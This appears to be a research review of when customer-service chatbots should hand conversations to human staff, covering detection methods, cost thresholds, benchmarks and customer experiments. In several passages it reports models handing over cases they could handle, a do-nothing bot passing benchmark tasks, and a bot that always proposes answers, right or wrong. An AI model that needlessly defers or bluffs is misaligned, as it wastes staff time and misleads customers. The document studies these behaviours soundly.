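Frustration is another possible sign that a conversation needs a person. Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues (2024), in *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!*, compared ways to detect it in 555 conversations from one week of a working phone system. Their company's bot either booked appointments or routed callers to a department. Three in-house experts judged about a third of the callers to be frustrated.

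| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords (insults, profanity, negative words) | 100% | 1% |
| Sentiment model, last message only | 51% | 58% |
| Sentiment model, whole conversation | 34% | 92% |
| Dialogue-breakdown detection | 78% | 46% |
| GPT-4o, no examples | 74% | 96% |
| GPT-4o, two examples | 92% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1, two examples | 75% | 96% |

The company was using the keyword method. It never raised a false alarm, but it missed almost all frustrated callers, because most of them did not swear or complain. They repeated themselves and gave short replies, about three words on average. In one typical case, the agent offered yet another unsuitable time to a caller who could come only after 6pm.

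The sentiment model did badly on whole conversations partly because it read the bot's frequent apologies as negative. Dialogue-breakdown detection looks for signs that a conversation has stalled, such as repeated requests, repeated answers and excessive length. It was more precise than the sentiment models, although it used no measure of emotion. However, the researchers trained it on data from their own system, whereas they used the sentiment models unmodified.

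The language models performed best overall. Their instructions explained that frustration can be subtle and listed repetition, rejected suggestions and long unresolved exchanges as signs. The models relied on context. With only the last message as input, GPT-4o's F1 score, averaged over frustrated and calm callers, fell from 0.86 to 0.67. Every method still had difficulty with long negotiations over appointment times, in which a calm caller may say "no" many times.

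GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are several generations old, and current models may well do better. Large models also cost more to run on every message. Ghassel, Li and Zhu (2025), in *Detect, Explain, Escalate*, cut that cost by 54 percent by having a small model check for breakdowns and pass only the harder cases to a larger one. Their "escalation" is from one model to another, so the saving is in the cost of detection, not in staff time.

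Transcripts leave out the caller's tone, and models that process speech directly do not yet detect it reliably. *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (2026) tested eight such models. Seven detected strong acted anger, but none reported mild frustration in the voice unless the words also expressed it. The researchers could examine the internal workings of two models, and in both, a trace of the frustrated tone was present at first but faded as the model approached its answer. The test used synthetic English speech, and real callers may sound different. Still, an anger trigger built on these models would probably miss a caller who is tense but polite.

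### Why high accuracy can mislead

Suppose 80 of 1,000 chats need a person, close to the rate in the IBM study. A rule that never hands over a chat is right about the other 920, so it is 92 percent accurate. A rule with 97 percent accuracy makes 30 errors, but accuracy does not distinguish missed handoffs from needless ones. The rule could miss 30 of the 80 chats, or catch all 80 and hand over 30 others needlessly.

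The table adds the costs from the earlier example, 6 for a worker's time and 24 for a failure left with the bot. The last two rows use Sandbank and colleagues' detection and false-alarm rates from the sales chats.

| Rule | Caught | Missed | Needless | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0 | 80 | 0 | 92% | 1,920 |
| 97% accurate, all errors missed handoffs | 50 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 1,020 |
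| 97% accurate, all errors needless handoffs | 80 | 0 | 30 | 97% | 660 |
| "Not trained" reply or request for a person | 43 | 37 | 120 | 84% | 1,866 |
| Sandbank and colleagues' model | 63 | 17 | 74 | 91% | 1,230 |

Sandbank and colleagues' model cuts the cost by more than a third, while the simple rule barely reduces it. But the model is less accurate than doing nothing, so a company that chose by accuracy would reject it.

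Precision also depends on how common frustrated callers are. GPT-4o without examples flagged 17 percent of the callers who were not frustrated. With a third of callers frustrated, 74 percent of its flags were right. If only 80 in 1,000 callers were frustrated and its error rates stayed the same, it would flag 77 of them along with 156 callers who were not frustrated, and its precision would fall to 33 percent.

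The same change can reverse the choice between two detectors. This calculation treats every frustrated caller as needing a person. When a third of 1,000 callers are frustrated, GPT-4o's errors cost about 2,900 without examples and about 4,100 with two examples, because the version with examples misses many more people. When only 80 are frustrated, the errors cost about 1,480 without examples and 1,140 with them, because the version with examples raises fewer false alarms.

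The mix of conversations in a test set often differs greatly from the mix a bot will handle in use. Half of the conversations in Mazza and Levi's set warranted a handoff, and more than 90 percent of the *Time to Transfer* chats contained at least one transferable message. Handing over every one of those chats at the start would be right nine times in ten. Before relying on a published precision figure, a company needs to estimate the share of its own conversations that need a person and recalculate the figure for that share.

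### What a label can and cannot establish

All these scores depend on the labels being correct, but the studies used quite different ones. AT&T's labels were based on what callers and staff did. A caller who hung up may have been frustrated, but Walker and colleagues note that the caller might also dislike automation or have a crying child. Some staff members took over at the first sign of trouble, while others gave the system time to recover, so a predictor trained on their decisions learns their habits as well as the callers' needs.

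Using expert judgment avoids some of this noise, but experts disagree with each other. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when judges agree no more than chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.72 for the IBM chats and only 0.48 for the frustrated callers. When experts disagree that often about who is frustrated, a small difference between two detectors may reflect how the researchers settled the disagreements.

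Agreement was much higher in *Time to Transfer*, at about 0.9, probably because the experts had definite criteria to follow. Those criteria included negative emotion and allowed for repetition, and the model's inputs included an emotion score and a measure of repetition, so part of its success came from recovering the experts' definition. Neither the high agreement nor the model's success shows whether customers in those chats would have been better off with a person.

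Recordings cannot settle whether a customer needed a person, because they show only what happened. If the conversation stayed with the bot, nobody knows what a worker would have achieved, and if a worker took over, nobody knows whether the bot would have recovered. Some customers want a refund that company policy forbids, which a worker would also have to refuse. Others would have got their answer from the bot one message later.

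Suppose experts mark 100 chats as needing a person, and a model gets a perfect score by flagging exactly those 100. If staff would solve 70 of them and the bot alone would solve 50, handing them all over solves 20 more. At the same costs as before, the company spends 600 on staff to avoid failures that would have cost 480, so it loses money despite the model's perfect score.

To measure the benefit, a company has to hand over some of the flagged chats at random, leave the rest with the bot and compare how often customers' problems are solved in each group. It should do the same with a sample of unflagged chats, since some of those customers may also do better with a person.

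## Tests of language models that decide for themselves when to hand over

Predictors trained on recorded conversations work alongside a bot and score the conversation. Many newer bots, including T-Tech's, have no separate predictor. The language model that writes the replies also decides whether to keep the conversation or hand it to staff, and the company can learn the model's threshold only by watching its decisions. Researchers have tested such decisions on single predictions with a recorded correct answer and on whole conversations in which a second language model plays the customer.

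### The threshold inside the model

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, who derived the basic threshold from two costs, also ran the main experiment with single predictions. They asked eight models, two each from Alibaba, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral, to predict real decisions taken from records: whether a hotel guest kept or cancelled a booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether paid reviewers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher.

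In the first turn, the model read the case and made a prediction. In the second, it saw its prediction and chose to act on it or pass the case to a person. The case usually came with a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91 percent of applicants with a credit score above 700. The researchers varied this figure and plotted how often each model handed over at each level of accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the results and took the accuracy at which the model handed over half the time as its implicit threshold.

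| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

With two possible answers, a guess is right half the time, so a threshold of 53 percent means the model acts on almost any prediction better than a guess. A threshold above 100 percent means the line never fell to half, so the model would hand over most cases even if its prediction were certain to be right. These figures are rough because a straight line hides the rises and falls in some of the curves.

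In the earlier example, where a worker's time costs 6 and an error 24, the right threshold is 75 percent. GPT-5-mini would usually keep a case with a 60 percent chance of success, at an average cost of 9.6 instead of 6. Mixtral 8x7B would usually hand over a case with a 95 percent chance of success, spending 6 to avoid an average cost of 1.2. Nobody had told the models the costs, so none of these thresholds is wrong in itself. But a company that moved from GPT-5-nano to the larger GPT-5-mini would lower its threshold by 38 percentage points without changing any of its rules, while moving from the smaller Qwen model to the larger one would raise it by 25. Model size does not predict the direction of the change, so a company has to measure the threshold again whenever it changes models.

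The researchers then removed the hint, so each model had to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. They inferred that estimate from how often the model handed over. If a model handed over 30 percent of cases, and had earlier handed over the same share when given a hint of 85 percent, they took 85 percent as its estimate. They compared estimated with actual accuracy for 304 combinations of a model and a type of case, such as applicants with high credit scores. The model was overconfident in 201 of them (66 percent).

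Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 80 percent, close to the true figure of 78 percent, but they were 38 points too low for one type of loan application and 27 points too high for one type of Wikipedia comment. A model's confidence also did not predict its threshold for handing over. Mixtral 8x7B's estimates of its own accuracy averaged 97 percent, yet it still tended to hand over, so better calibration alone would not correct its handoffs.

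The method assumes that without the hint, handoffs depend only on confidence. A fifth set of cases, moral dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, gives some reason to doubt that. The six models tested handed over between 68 and 100 percent of these cases, with or without the hint. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret this as appropriate uncertainty about questions with no correct answer. But the models also behaved as if they had been instructed to hand over sensitive topics, though nobody had written such a rule. A company's bot could easily have a trigger like this without the company knowing.

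### Telling the model what errors cost

For two of the models, the researchers added a sentence saying that acting on a wrong answer costs four times as much as handing over, the same ratio as in the running example. They also tried letting the models reason longer before choosing. A choice was correct if the model handed over when the hinted accuracy was below 75 percent and acted when it was higher.

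| Correct choices | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change helped much alone. Reasoning improved its predictions but also made it hand over less often, so it acted too often. GPT-5-mini gained from each change, perhaps because OpenAI's lowest setting still allows some reasoning. The runs with more reasoning used only 50 cases per condition, so small differences mean little. Even with the best combination, the model chose wrongly in about one case in eight, although its input included the decisive percentage.

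Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better. The researchers trained the Qwen model on worked answers that showed how to get the error rate from the accuracy in the hint, multiply it by the cost ratio and hand over if the result is above 1. At 80 percent accuracy and a ratio of 4, the result is 0.20 × 4 = 0.8, so the model should act. After training on three of the four kinds of decision, with ratios from 2 to 50, the model chose correctly in 98 to 100 percent of cases. It also did so for the film ratings, which were not in the training data.

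Without the hint, the fine-tuned model's score on hotel bookings and loans fell from 100 to about 84 percent. Its arithmetic was still right, but it made up the missing accuracy figure, usually between 75 and 85 percent. A made-up figure matters little when errors are very minor or very serious, because the same choice is then right for most cases. It matters much more at a ratio of 4, where the model chose correctly only 48 to 68 percent of the time.

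A language model can learn the rule for a low-confidence trigger almost perfectly, but it cannot be relied on to supply the accuracy figure used in the rule. A company might calculate that figure from its own records and give it to the model with each new case. For late parcels, for example, the figure could be the share of past conversations that the bot resolved without repeat contact. It is not yet known whether this would work in customer service. The experiment used predictions with two possible answers and a single decision on each, and it did not include customers who lost patience, asked for a person or added a detail that changed the problem.

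### Simulated customers and the transfer tool

Simulated service tests look more like real support. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built a widely used one, *τ-bench*, at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service bots. A language model plays a customer whose written instructions might be to return a water bottle and exchange an office chair for the cheapest version. The bot gets a company policy and tools for reading and changing a mock database of shop orders or flight bookings. Another tool transfers the customer to a person and leaves the database unchanged.

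The policy tells the bot to use this tool "if and only if" the request is beyond what it can do. It includes no trigger for anger, low confidence, repeated failure or a request for a person. Read literally, it requires the bot to keep handling an ordinary exchange even if the customer asks for a person. The airline bot must also refuse requests that break the rules, so it has to decide whether to refuse or hand over. It should transfer a customer who wants to cancel a partly flown trip, but not one who wants to change the number of passengers, because the policy states that even a human agent cannot make that change.

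Yao and colleagues score a conversation by comparing the final database with the correct one and, in some tasks, checking that the bot gave the customer certain facts. Since a handoff leaves the database alone, the score cannot distinguish it from a refusal. In tasks with no required facts, the bot's mistakes score as follows:

| Right response | What the bot did | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Change the booking | Transferred the customer | Fail |
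| Refuse | Transferred the customer | Pass |
| Transfer the customer | Refused | Pass |
| Transfer the customer | Made a forbidden change | Fail |

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that a bot doing nothing passed 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks.

In *EVA-Bench*, Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues (2026) test voice bots with a simulated caller who speaks. The 213 scenarios cover airline customers and employees who need help with HR or IT issues. Each caller has a goal, a personality and a decision tree that fixes its choices in advance. Its instructions also determine whether it accepts a transfer to a live agent. This makes the tests repeatable, but they cannot measure how real callers would respond to an offered handoff. In Intercom's experience, most customers accept one.

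EVA-Bench also scores task completion by the final state of the database, but it adds a language-model judge that checks whether the bot followed its policy. It may therefore catch an improper transfer that would pass in τ-bench.

### When the customer insists on a person

*τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added a telecom service in which the simulated customer also has tools, so the bot has to guide the customer through repairs. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested five recent models on this version, and they averaged between 86 and 91 percent. GPT-4o, the best model in the original τ-bench, had completed 61 percent of the retail tasks and 35 percent of the airline tasks.

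Wu and colleagues studied how bots respond to bad advice. Each simulated customer suggested an action that was not part of the correct solution and claimed it would fix the problem. In the standard version, the customer dropped the idea if the bot advised against it. In a harder version, the customer insisted until the bot explained why the action would not help.

In one of the harder telecom conversations, a customer cannot send picture messages and is sure that a transfer to a person will solve the problem. The bot, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, says some checks remain and suggests checking Wi-Fi calling and app permissions first. The customer resets the network settings, changes the Wi-Fi calling setting and grants the permission, then reports that the messages still fail and demands a person. The bot concludes that it has no standard steps left and hands the conversation over.

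Wu and colleagues count this as a failure because the transfer was the bad advice. Under other rules, it would be acceptable. By default, Fin would have transferred the customer at the first clear request. In Dada and colleagues' model, the best policy for a chatbot is to try every solution it has and then transfer, which this bot did if its list of steps was complete. Whether a handoff like this is needless depends on whether the company treats a request for a person as sufficient reason to transfer or as the customer's suggestion for fixing the phone.

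An airline conversation raises the same doubt. A customer wants to cancel a flight that has already landed and get full compensation. The bot refuses, and the customer asks whether it is calling them a liar and demands a supervisor. Wu and colleagues call the resulting transfer unhelpful, but under the airline policy in the original τ-bench, requests to cancel a trip already flown go to a person.

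Even in the standard version, where the customer drops a suggestion if the bot advises against it, telecom scores fell from 92 to 66 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 88 to 76 percent for GPT 5.5. They changed by less than four points for the other three models. These results show that models with similar scores in ordinary conversations can differ greatly in how well they resist a customer's bad suggestions. The drops are not rates of needless handoffs, because each score combines results from a small set of suggestions for that service.

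The researchers also told some bots to expect insistence and defend their reasoning. On the airline tasks with insistent customers, this cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's relative loss from 53 to 16 percent. In a live service, the same instruction could also keep customers who have a good reason to want a person from reaching one, a harm the benchmark's score would not measure.

### Counting wrong and missed handoffs

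Tests of recent models rarely report how often a model hands over needlessly or how often it fails to hand over when it should, though a company choosing a model would want to know both. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) sorted the failures on a small set of τ²-bench telecom tasks and found one premature transfer, where the bot handed over instead of troubleshooting, but one case is too few to estimate a rate.

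*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) counts "premature commitments", in which the bot took an action it should not have taken, a category that overlaps with missed handoffs. There were 60 in 540 τ²-bench conversations, or 11 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 6 to 17 percent), with 58 in the 300 airline conversations and 2 in the 240 retail ones. The right response was sometimes a refusal and may sometimes have been a transfer, and the count does not separate the two.

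Another language model reviewing the conversations would not reliably find these errors. Reviewing models of the GPT-4.1 class accepted between 9 and 11 of the 11 premature commitments that people had confirmed. The best reviewer still accepted 6 when it had no copy of the policy.

*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) includes handoffs in its scoring. The team at the phone-software company Dialpad extracted common workflows from about 350,000 real support transcripts and turned them into 500 test scenarios. A bot can pass by solving the problem, transferring the customer appropriately or recognising that the request is out of scope, provided that it also follows the workflow and does not claim actions it never took. Five language models judged every conversation because simple automatic checks cannot determine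 whether a transfer was appropriate.

The best of the 17 bots, running on GPT-5.4, passed 45 percent of the scenarios on average. The strictest judge passed 34 percent of its conversations and the most lenient 59 percent. Agreement between judges averaged a kappa of 0.52, about the same as for the experts who labelled frustrated callers. Laskar and colleagues had no human verdicts to show which judge was most accurate. Their pass rate also counts good transfers and solved problems together, so it doesn't measure handoffs separately.

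*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withholds information that an AI agent needs and reports the precision and recall of the agent's questions to people. A service test could report the same measures for handoffs if its designers marked in advance which scenarios needed a person.

### A bank's bot for customers in distress

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports precision and recall for handoffs. The bot, built at the British bank NatWest, asks questions to find the right team for customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments. A separate language model checks for reasons to end the automated chat, such as signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to stop. If it finds one, it directs the customer elsewhere, for example to a specialist team's direct phone line. Mazza and Levi's program would not count giving a customer a phone number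 as a handoff.

Atreya and colleagues report precision and recall both above 90 percent across the main handoff scenarios. They do not report how many test cases needed a handoff, so the precision may not carry over to live use. If half the test cases needed one, a detector that caught 90 percent of those cases and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the rest would have a precision of 90 percent. If only 80 in 1,000 real customers needed a handoff, its precision would be 44 percent. A bank might well accept the needless handoffs to avoid leaving vulnerable customers with a bot, but it would need enough staff to handle the extra conversations.

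The team measured these rates with a set of trigger phrases. If the phrases were plain statements, such as a wish to end the chat, high recall would be fairly easy. Distress can be much less explicit, and keywords caught almost none of the frustrated callers in Hernandez Caralt and colleagues' study.

To test how well the bot sorted cases, the team also created about 3,000 synthetic ones. Language models played "digital twins" of past customers, using transcripts of their phone calls and details of their transactions. Bank experts also held test conversations with the bot, and both they and a GPT-4.1 judge gave yes-or-no ratings. The experts and the GPT-4.1 judge agreed 79 to 92 percent of the time on criteria such as factual accuracy, but only about 60 percent on empathy and frustration, where coin tosses would produce 50 percent agreement. Automated ratings are therefore weakest on what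 a distress trigger has to detect, and Atreya and colleagues suggest that people may need to check emotionally difficult cases in live use.

### What simulated customers cannot show

A simulated customer can cause failures that appear to be the bot's fault. When Bogavelli and colleagues checked trials of four systems, they had to rerun 12 percent, almost always because the simulated customer had strayed from its instructions. Without such a check, some of these conversations would have counted as bot failures. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated customers sometimes approve a bot's proposal without checking it, but add that real customers also vary in skill and knowledge.

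Simulated customers can also differ when they do follow their instructions. In *τ-Emotion-Bench*, Singh, Saeidi and colleagues (2026) gave simulated customers emotions such as frustration or anxiety and let them leave if they became dissatisfied. The model GLM-5.3 completed 52 percent of tasks when one language model played the customer and 79 percent when another did. A check of 6,961 failed conversations confirmed only 124 customer errors, so such errors probably do not explain the gap. More likely, the two simulators differ in how they express the same emotion and how soon they give up. A company that used such a test to decide how angry a customer must be before a handoff would be fitting that threshold to the simulator's behavior, which may be very different from that of its real customers.

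NatWest's digital twins are closer to real people, but their transcripts come from phone calls, and customers may not write to a bot the way they speak on the phone. The designers of a test also decide how many of its customers are angry, confused or determined to reach a person. A company therefore cannot use the results to predict how many handoffs it will have.

In the Dialpad test, as Laskar and colleagues describe it, the conversation ends when the bot transfers the customer, and no worker takes over. The test therefore can't measure how long customers wait in a queue, whether staff can make sense of the bot's notes, or whether customers come back later with the same problem.

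## Laboratory experiments on how customers respond to handoffs

Unlike simulated customers, real customers lose time when they wait, and many decide at the outset whether to try the bot or wait for a person. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) studied that decision in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, using participants who had to sit through some of the waits they chose.

### A sure wait or a possible transfer

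The researchers first asked 400 people, in two waves, to recall a recent contact with a bot or a live agent.

| | Bot | Live agent |
|---|---|---|
| Waited less than a minute | 77–79% | 24–33% |
| Request resolved | 34–42% | 79–87% |
| Satisfaction (out of 5) | 2.2 | 3.1 |

These results rely on people's memories, and people may take different problems to bots than to staff, so we don't know how far the gap in resolution overstates or understates the difference in skill. Still, it is clear enough that bots respond quickly but often fail, while staff take longer to reach and usually succeed.

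The experiments turned this into a choice between two channels. In the agent channel, the participant waited in line and then got a certain solution. In the bot channel, service started at once, but the bot had a stated chance p of success. If it failed, the participant joined a line and then saw an agent, who always solved the problem. The average time in the bot channel was therefore

bot's time + (1 − p) × (wait after failure + agent's time)

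If every stage lasts 20 seconds and the bot has a 50 percent chance of success, the bot channel takes an average of 20 + 0.5 × 40 = 40 seconds, the same as waiting for the agent. The average is 30 seconds if the chance of success is 75 percent, and 50 seconds if it is 25 percent.

Each participant made 33 choices in three sets of 11. One set varied the bot's chance of success, another varied its speed, and the third varied the wait after a failure. In each set, the agent channel was faster on average in the first five choices, the two channels tied in the sixth, and the bot channel was faster in the last five. Someone who cared only about average time would pick the bot about 5.5 times out of 11. Participants then had to sit through three of their choices, drawn at random, before they got their money. Half the design used times twice as long as the other half.

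That makes the choices more credible than answers to a questionnaire. Still, waiting 80 seconds in front of a screen during a paid task is milder than waiting in a real support queue.

### Three reasons to avoid the bot

People might avoid the bot channel because they dislike being transferred (transfer aversion), not knowing how long they will wait (risk aversion), or dealing with software (algorithm aversion). Kagan and colleagues separated these explanations by randomly assigning 597 participants to different versions of the same choices.

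| Version | How the second channel differs from the first | Dislikes that could reduce its use |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, fixed stages | Always two stages of service | Transfer |
| No labels, chance of failure | One or two stages | Transfer, risk |
| Labelled "chatbot" and "live agent" | One or two stages, starting with a bot | Transfer, risk, algorithm |

In the version with fixed stages, the researchers adjusted the durations so that the average times matched those in the other versions. Participants chose the two-stage channel 4.47 times out of 11 when times were short and 4.32 times when they were long. The prediction was 5.5 times, so they chose it 9 to 11 percentage points less often than predicted, even though this version involved no uncertainty and no bot.

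For the other two dislikes, the paper gives regression coefficients on a log-odds scale, where a negative number means less use of the bot channel.

| Change | Short times | Long times |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the uncertainty | +1.80 | +2.59 |
| Adding the labels | −0.05 | −1.12 |

Elsewhere in the paper, a coefficient of −0.82 corresponds to a drop of 4.4 percentage points and one of −1.74 to a drop of 9.9. By that rough conversion, uncertainty reduced use of the bot channel by about 10 points with short times and 15 with long ones. The labels made no difference with short times and reduced use by perhaps 6 points with long ones. The 6-point effect is shaky because it was significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.046).

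Kagan and colleagues call the first two dislikes together "gatekeeper aversion", after Shumsky and Pinker's gatekeeper models. This aversion accounts for most of the reluctance in this experiment. When the two-stage channel was faster on average, someone minimising time would always have chosen it, but only 30 to 90 percent of participants did, depending on the version and the size of the time saving.

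Two small preliminary tests also found no dislike of bots as such. When 113 people chose between a bot and a human agent that took equally long, 56 chose the human. When 100 people chose between two processes that might end in a transfer and differed only in whether a bot or a human started them, 49 chose the one that started with a human.

However, the "human" in these tests was a set of prompts to click through. In a later experiment with short times, research assistants played the live agents in a real chat, and use of the bot fell by 7.0 points compared with the scripted version. It fell by 9.9 points when participants instead had to hold down a button during the agent's service, which was meant to feel more like a continuous conversation. Kagan and colleagues interpret both drops as algorithm aversion. The first could equally reflect a preference for human contact, though the difference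 hardly matters to a company planning its staffing. Experiments that only label an agent as human probably understate how much customers want a person.

The estimate for transfers is the least reliable of the three because it is measured against a calculation rather than another group of participants. Participants who added up the stages incorrectly would also fail to choose the faster channel.

If customers really do dislike transfers, the basic decision rule leaves out a loss. Suppose that, in the earlier example, this dislike adds a loss of 2. The total loss from a handoff then rises from 6 to 8, and the threshold falls from 75 to 67 percent. A customer who goes straight to a person avoids the added loss, so companies have a reason to spot hard cases before the bot starts on them.

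### Making the bot channel more attractive

Kagan and colleagues then tested two remedies on 427 new participants, using the labelled version as the baseline. One remedy was to display the average total time for each channel. This raised use of the bot by up to 20 points when the times were long, but had no significant effect when they were short.

Participants could already have worked out the averages from the figures on their screens, so part of the reluctance to use a bot when waits are long must come from misjudging the time. A company can correct that by stating the time, but it has to know its average waits and state them honestly, including the wait after a failed attempt.

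The other test compared the baseline bot, which admitted when it could not solve a request, with one that always proposed a solution, right or wrong. With short times, participants chose the second bot 5 to 10 percentage points less often when the bot channel was faster. With long times, there was no significant difference. The waits and the chances of success were the same in both versions, so participants were reacting to the wrong answer itself and not to any time it wasted. In a real conversation, a wrong answer also delays the handoff, so the harm could be larger.

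Each remedy worked at only one of the two lengths. Kagan and colleagues suggest that people pay attention to the bot's manner when little is at stake and to time when more is. That is plausible, but finding out which remedy helps in an ordinary support queue would require a test with waits of several minutes.

Participants chose the bot more often when the wait for a person after a failure was shorter. This wait was one of the quantities that varied across the 33 choices, and it had no separate treatment group.

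The researchers used these choices to estimate how customers would divide between the channels, and then calculated how much staff a company would need to keep its promised waits. Their baseline had a bluffing bot, no stated averages and one queue for everybody. If customers whom the bot had failed waited 10 percent less than those who went straight to the agent's queue, staffing costs fell by at most 11.5 to 14.7 percent, depending on how capable the bot was. Each of the other two remedies saved less on its own, and all three together saved up to 19.7 percent.

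The 19.7 percent saving is a peak, reached when the bot solves half its requests and the queue is moderately long. Customers prefer the human agent whatever the company does if the queue is very short, and they already choose the bot if it is very long. The bots in the survey solved fewer than half of their requests. More importantly, the whole saving comes from customers who choose to switch to the bot. A company that already makes everyone start with the bot would therefore not get this saving, though it may have other reasons to shorten the wait after the bot fails.

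### Starting again after a transfer

In Kagan and colleagues' demonstration of the two channels, an agent who took over from the bot needed as long as one who had served the customer from the beginning, so the bot's attempt effectively saved no work. The same three researchers, writing as Dada and colleagues, say that service usually restarts completely when a chatbot transfers a customer to a person, and that customers prefer a warm transfer to a cold one.

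The experiments do not show how much of transfer aversion is a dislike of starting again. Kagan and colleagues list the smoothness of the transition among the features they left out. A test would need to keep the waits equal and vary only whether the agent opens with a summary or asks the customer to explain the problem again. For companies whose bots already pass on a record of the conversation, a good summary could remove much of the aversion to handoffs if repetition is the main irritant, but it would help much less if customers mainly dislike the interruption and the second queue.

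### Mentioning a person early or late

In a 2022 study of customers' aggression towards companies after chatbot failures, Yu-Shan Huang and Paula Dootson compared telling customers at the start that staff were available with telling them only after the chatbot had failed. According to QUT, the Australian university where Dootson works, customers told after the failure were more likely to respond emotionally, which can lead to aggression. The researchers advise companies to mention the option early.

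Among customers who felt they had taken a large part in the service, the result reversed, and mentioning staff early produced more aggression than mentioning them late. Huang and Dootson suggest that these customers want a relationship with an employee, so they take an early mention as a sign that the company has staff but did not think them worth an employee's time. The blender customer, who had done much of the checking, might well belong to this group. Advice to mention staff early in every script does not account for these customers.

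The evidence for a rule that would apply to every conversation is weak. InQueensland's *Computer says no* (2022) reports a sample of 145 people, which is small for a finding that reverses between subgroups. It describes the outcome as customers' intention to be aggressive, and people may behave better or worse than they predict. QUT reports no effect sizes.

Mentioning that a person is available is also weaker than offering a handoff, but an early mention could still send many more customers to staff before the bot has tried to help. A company testing the wording should therefore count handoffs and solved problems as well as angry messages.

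### Angry customers and bots with a human face

Anger triggers are based on the idea that an upset customer is better off with a person. In *Blame the Bot*, Crolic, Thomaz and colleagues (2022) tested the narrower question of whether giving the bot a human name and face makes matters worse while the customer is still dealing with it.

In four online experiments, participants imagined a problem with a camera purchase and then chatted with a scripted bot. The bot was either a plain version called "the Automated Customer Service Center" or a humanlike one called "Jamie", which had a portrait and wrote in the first person. To provoke anger, the scenario added frustrations such as waiting on hold and being transferred between representatives.

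The table gives average ratings from angry participants. The sample sizes also include people in the experiments' other conditions.

| Sample | Measure | Plain bot | Humanlike bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 197 | Satisfaction (1–5) | 2.58 | 2.09 |
| 365 | Opinion of the company (1–7) | 5.06 | 4.28 |
| 171 | Intention to buy (1–7) | 3.57 | 2.73 |
| 302 | Opinion of the company (1–7) | 4.63 | 3.90 |

The first and third experiments also had a neutral scenario, and the bot's appearance made no significant difference among participants who read that scenario. A companion study found the opposite pattern for sadness, with satisfaction of 2.53 for the humanlike bot and 1.90 for the plain one. A trigger that reacts to any "negative" message therefore groups together customers who may want different treatment.

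Crolic and colleagues attribute the effect to disappointed expectations. In the third experiment, participants expected more of Jamie than of the plain bot before the chat (5.50 against 4.94 out of 7) but rated the two about equally afterwards. In the second experiment, the bot's appearance did not affect angry participants' opinion of the company when the bot fully solved the problem.

In the last experiment, some participants first read a warning that the bot might find the problem too complex, ending "please don't get your hopes too high". The warning closed the gap between the bots, with Jamie rated 4.32 and the plain bot 4.25. But the plain bot without a warning scored 4.63, the highest of the four conditions. For a service that handles complaints, dropping the portrait looks at least as good as keeping it and adding a warning.

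The researchers also analysed real chats with a telecom company's humanlike bot, 34,639 of which customers had rated. Customers who wrote angrily gave lower ratings if they addressed the bot by name, but using the name made no difference among customers who showed no anger. This gives the experiments some support outside imagined scenarios, although the result is a correlation that only just reaches statistical significance, and only 7.5 percent of chats had a rating.

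Except in the version where the bot solved everything, the scripted chats ended with a promise that a representative would get in touch, which would count as a handoff in Mazza and Levi's program. Participants were rating a bot that had not finished the job and a person who had not yet appeared, so no one learned whether the representative would have restored their goodwill. Crolic and colleagues suggest sending angry customers straight to staff, but they did not test this in their experiments, and they note that it costs more and assumes the employee can do more than the bot.

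Other experiments compare bots with people after a service failure. *Who did what and when?* found that customers were less satisfied and less willing to return when a bot tried to make amends than when an employee did. The gap was larger for symbolic amends, such as an apology, than for economic ones, and a prompt response from the bot narrowed it. On this evidence, a bot could reasonably issue a refund but leave a serious apology to staff. *Understanding consumer reactions to chatbot service failures* used a Wizard-of-Oz design, in which a hidden person can play the part of the software. Participants judged a failed service less harshly when they dealt with a human agent and more harshly when they dealt with a chatbot.

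Both studies compared an employee with a bot, and the employee did better. But a customer who reaches an employee through a handoff has already spent time with a bot that failed, and may be harder to satisfy than one who started with the employee.

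## Field experiments on what happens after the handoff

The angry participants in Crolic and colleagues' experiments never met the representative the bot had promised them. Wang and colleagues followed real customers after the handoff in an August 2024 trial on Taobao, which covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats.

One example chat in their paper shows a handoff that went well. A customer had paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598. The bot apologised but didn't ask about the missing money, and it replied to a screenshot of the refund by saying there was no problem with it. A worker then took over, asked for the order number and found a service fee that the customer had left out of the refund claim. The worker refunded the rest, and the customer said thank you twice.

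### What Alibaba randomised

Taobao's support workers are remote gig workers. Alibaba used their employee IDs to assign 302 of them to supervise the bot and 345 to work without it. Neither group had the bot for the first two weeks of August. The supervising group then had it from 15 to 31 August, and Alibaba gave it to everyone on 1 September, so the comparison lasts only 17 days.

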